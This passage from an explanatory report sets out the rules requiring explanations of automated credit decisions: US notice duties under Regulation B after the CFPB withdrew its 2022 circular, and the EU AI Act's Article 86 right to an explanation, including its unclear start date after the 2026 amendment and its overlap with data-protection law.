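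These duties remained in force in late 2026. A 2022 circular had addressed refusals based on complex algorithms, but the CFPB withdrew it on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal didn't change Regulation B or the official interpretation. According to *Navigating Disagreement*, a final rule from April 2026 changed other parts of the regulation but left the notice requirements in place.

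### The European right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers credit scoring because the Act lists it as a high-risk use. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, explanations must be "clear and meaningful" and must describe the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right to an explanation applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

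The article doesn't mention feature attributions. A narrative that only put the loan table into words would probably not be enough, because it would leave out that software made the decision and how the limit of 0.40 determined it.

It is unclear whether applicants can already use this right. A consumer guide by Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as its start date. A later amendment, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. The amendment didn't postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk without specifying whether Article 86 applies in the meantime.

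Some lenders may not have to comply even after December 2027, because the Act will generally apply to high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that the article may add little in practice, because the EU's data-protection regulation already contains an equivalent right to an explanation.
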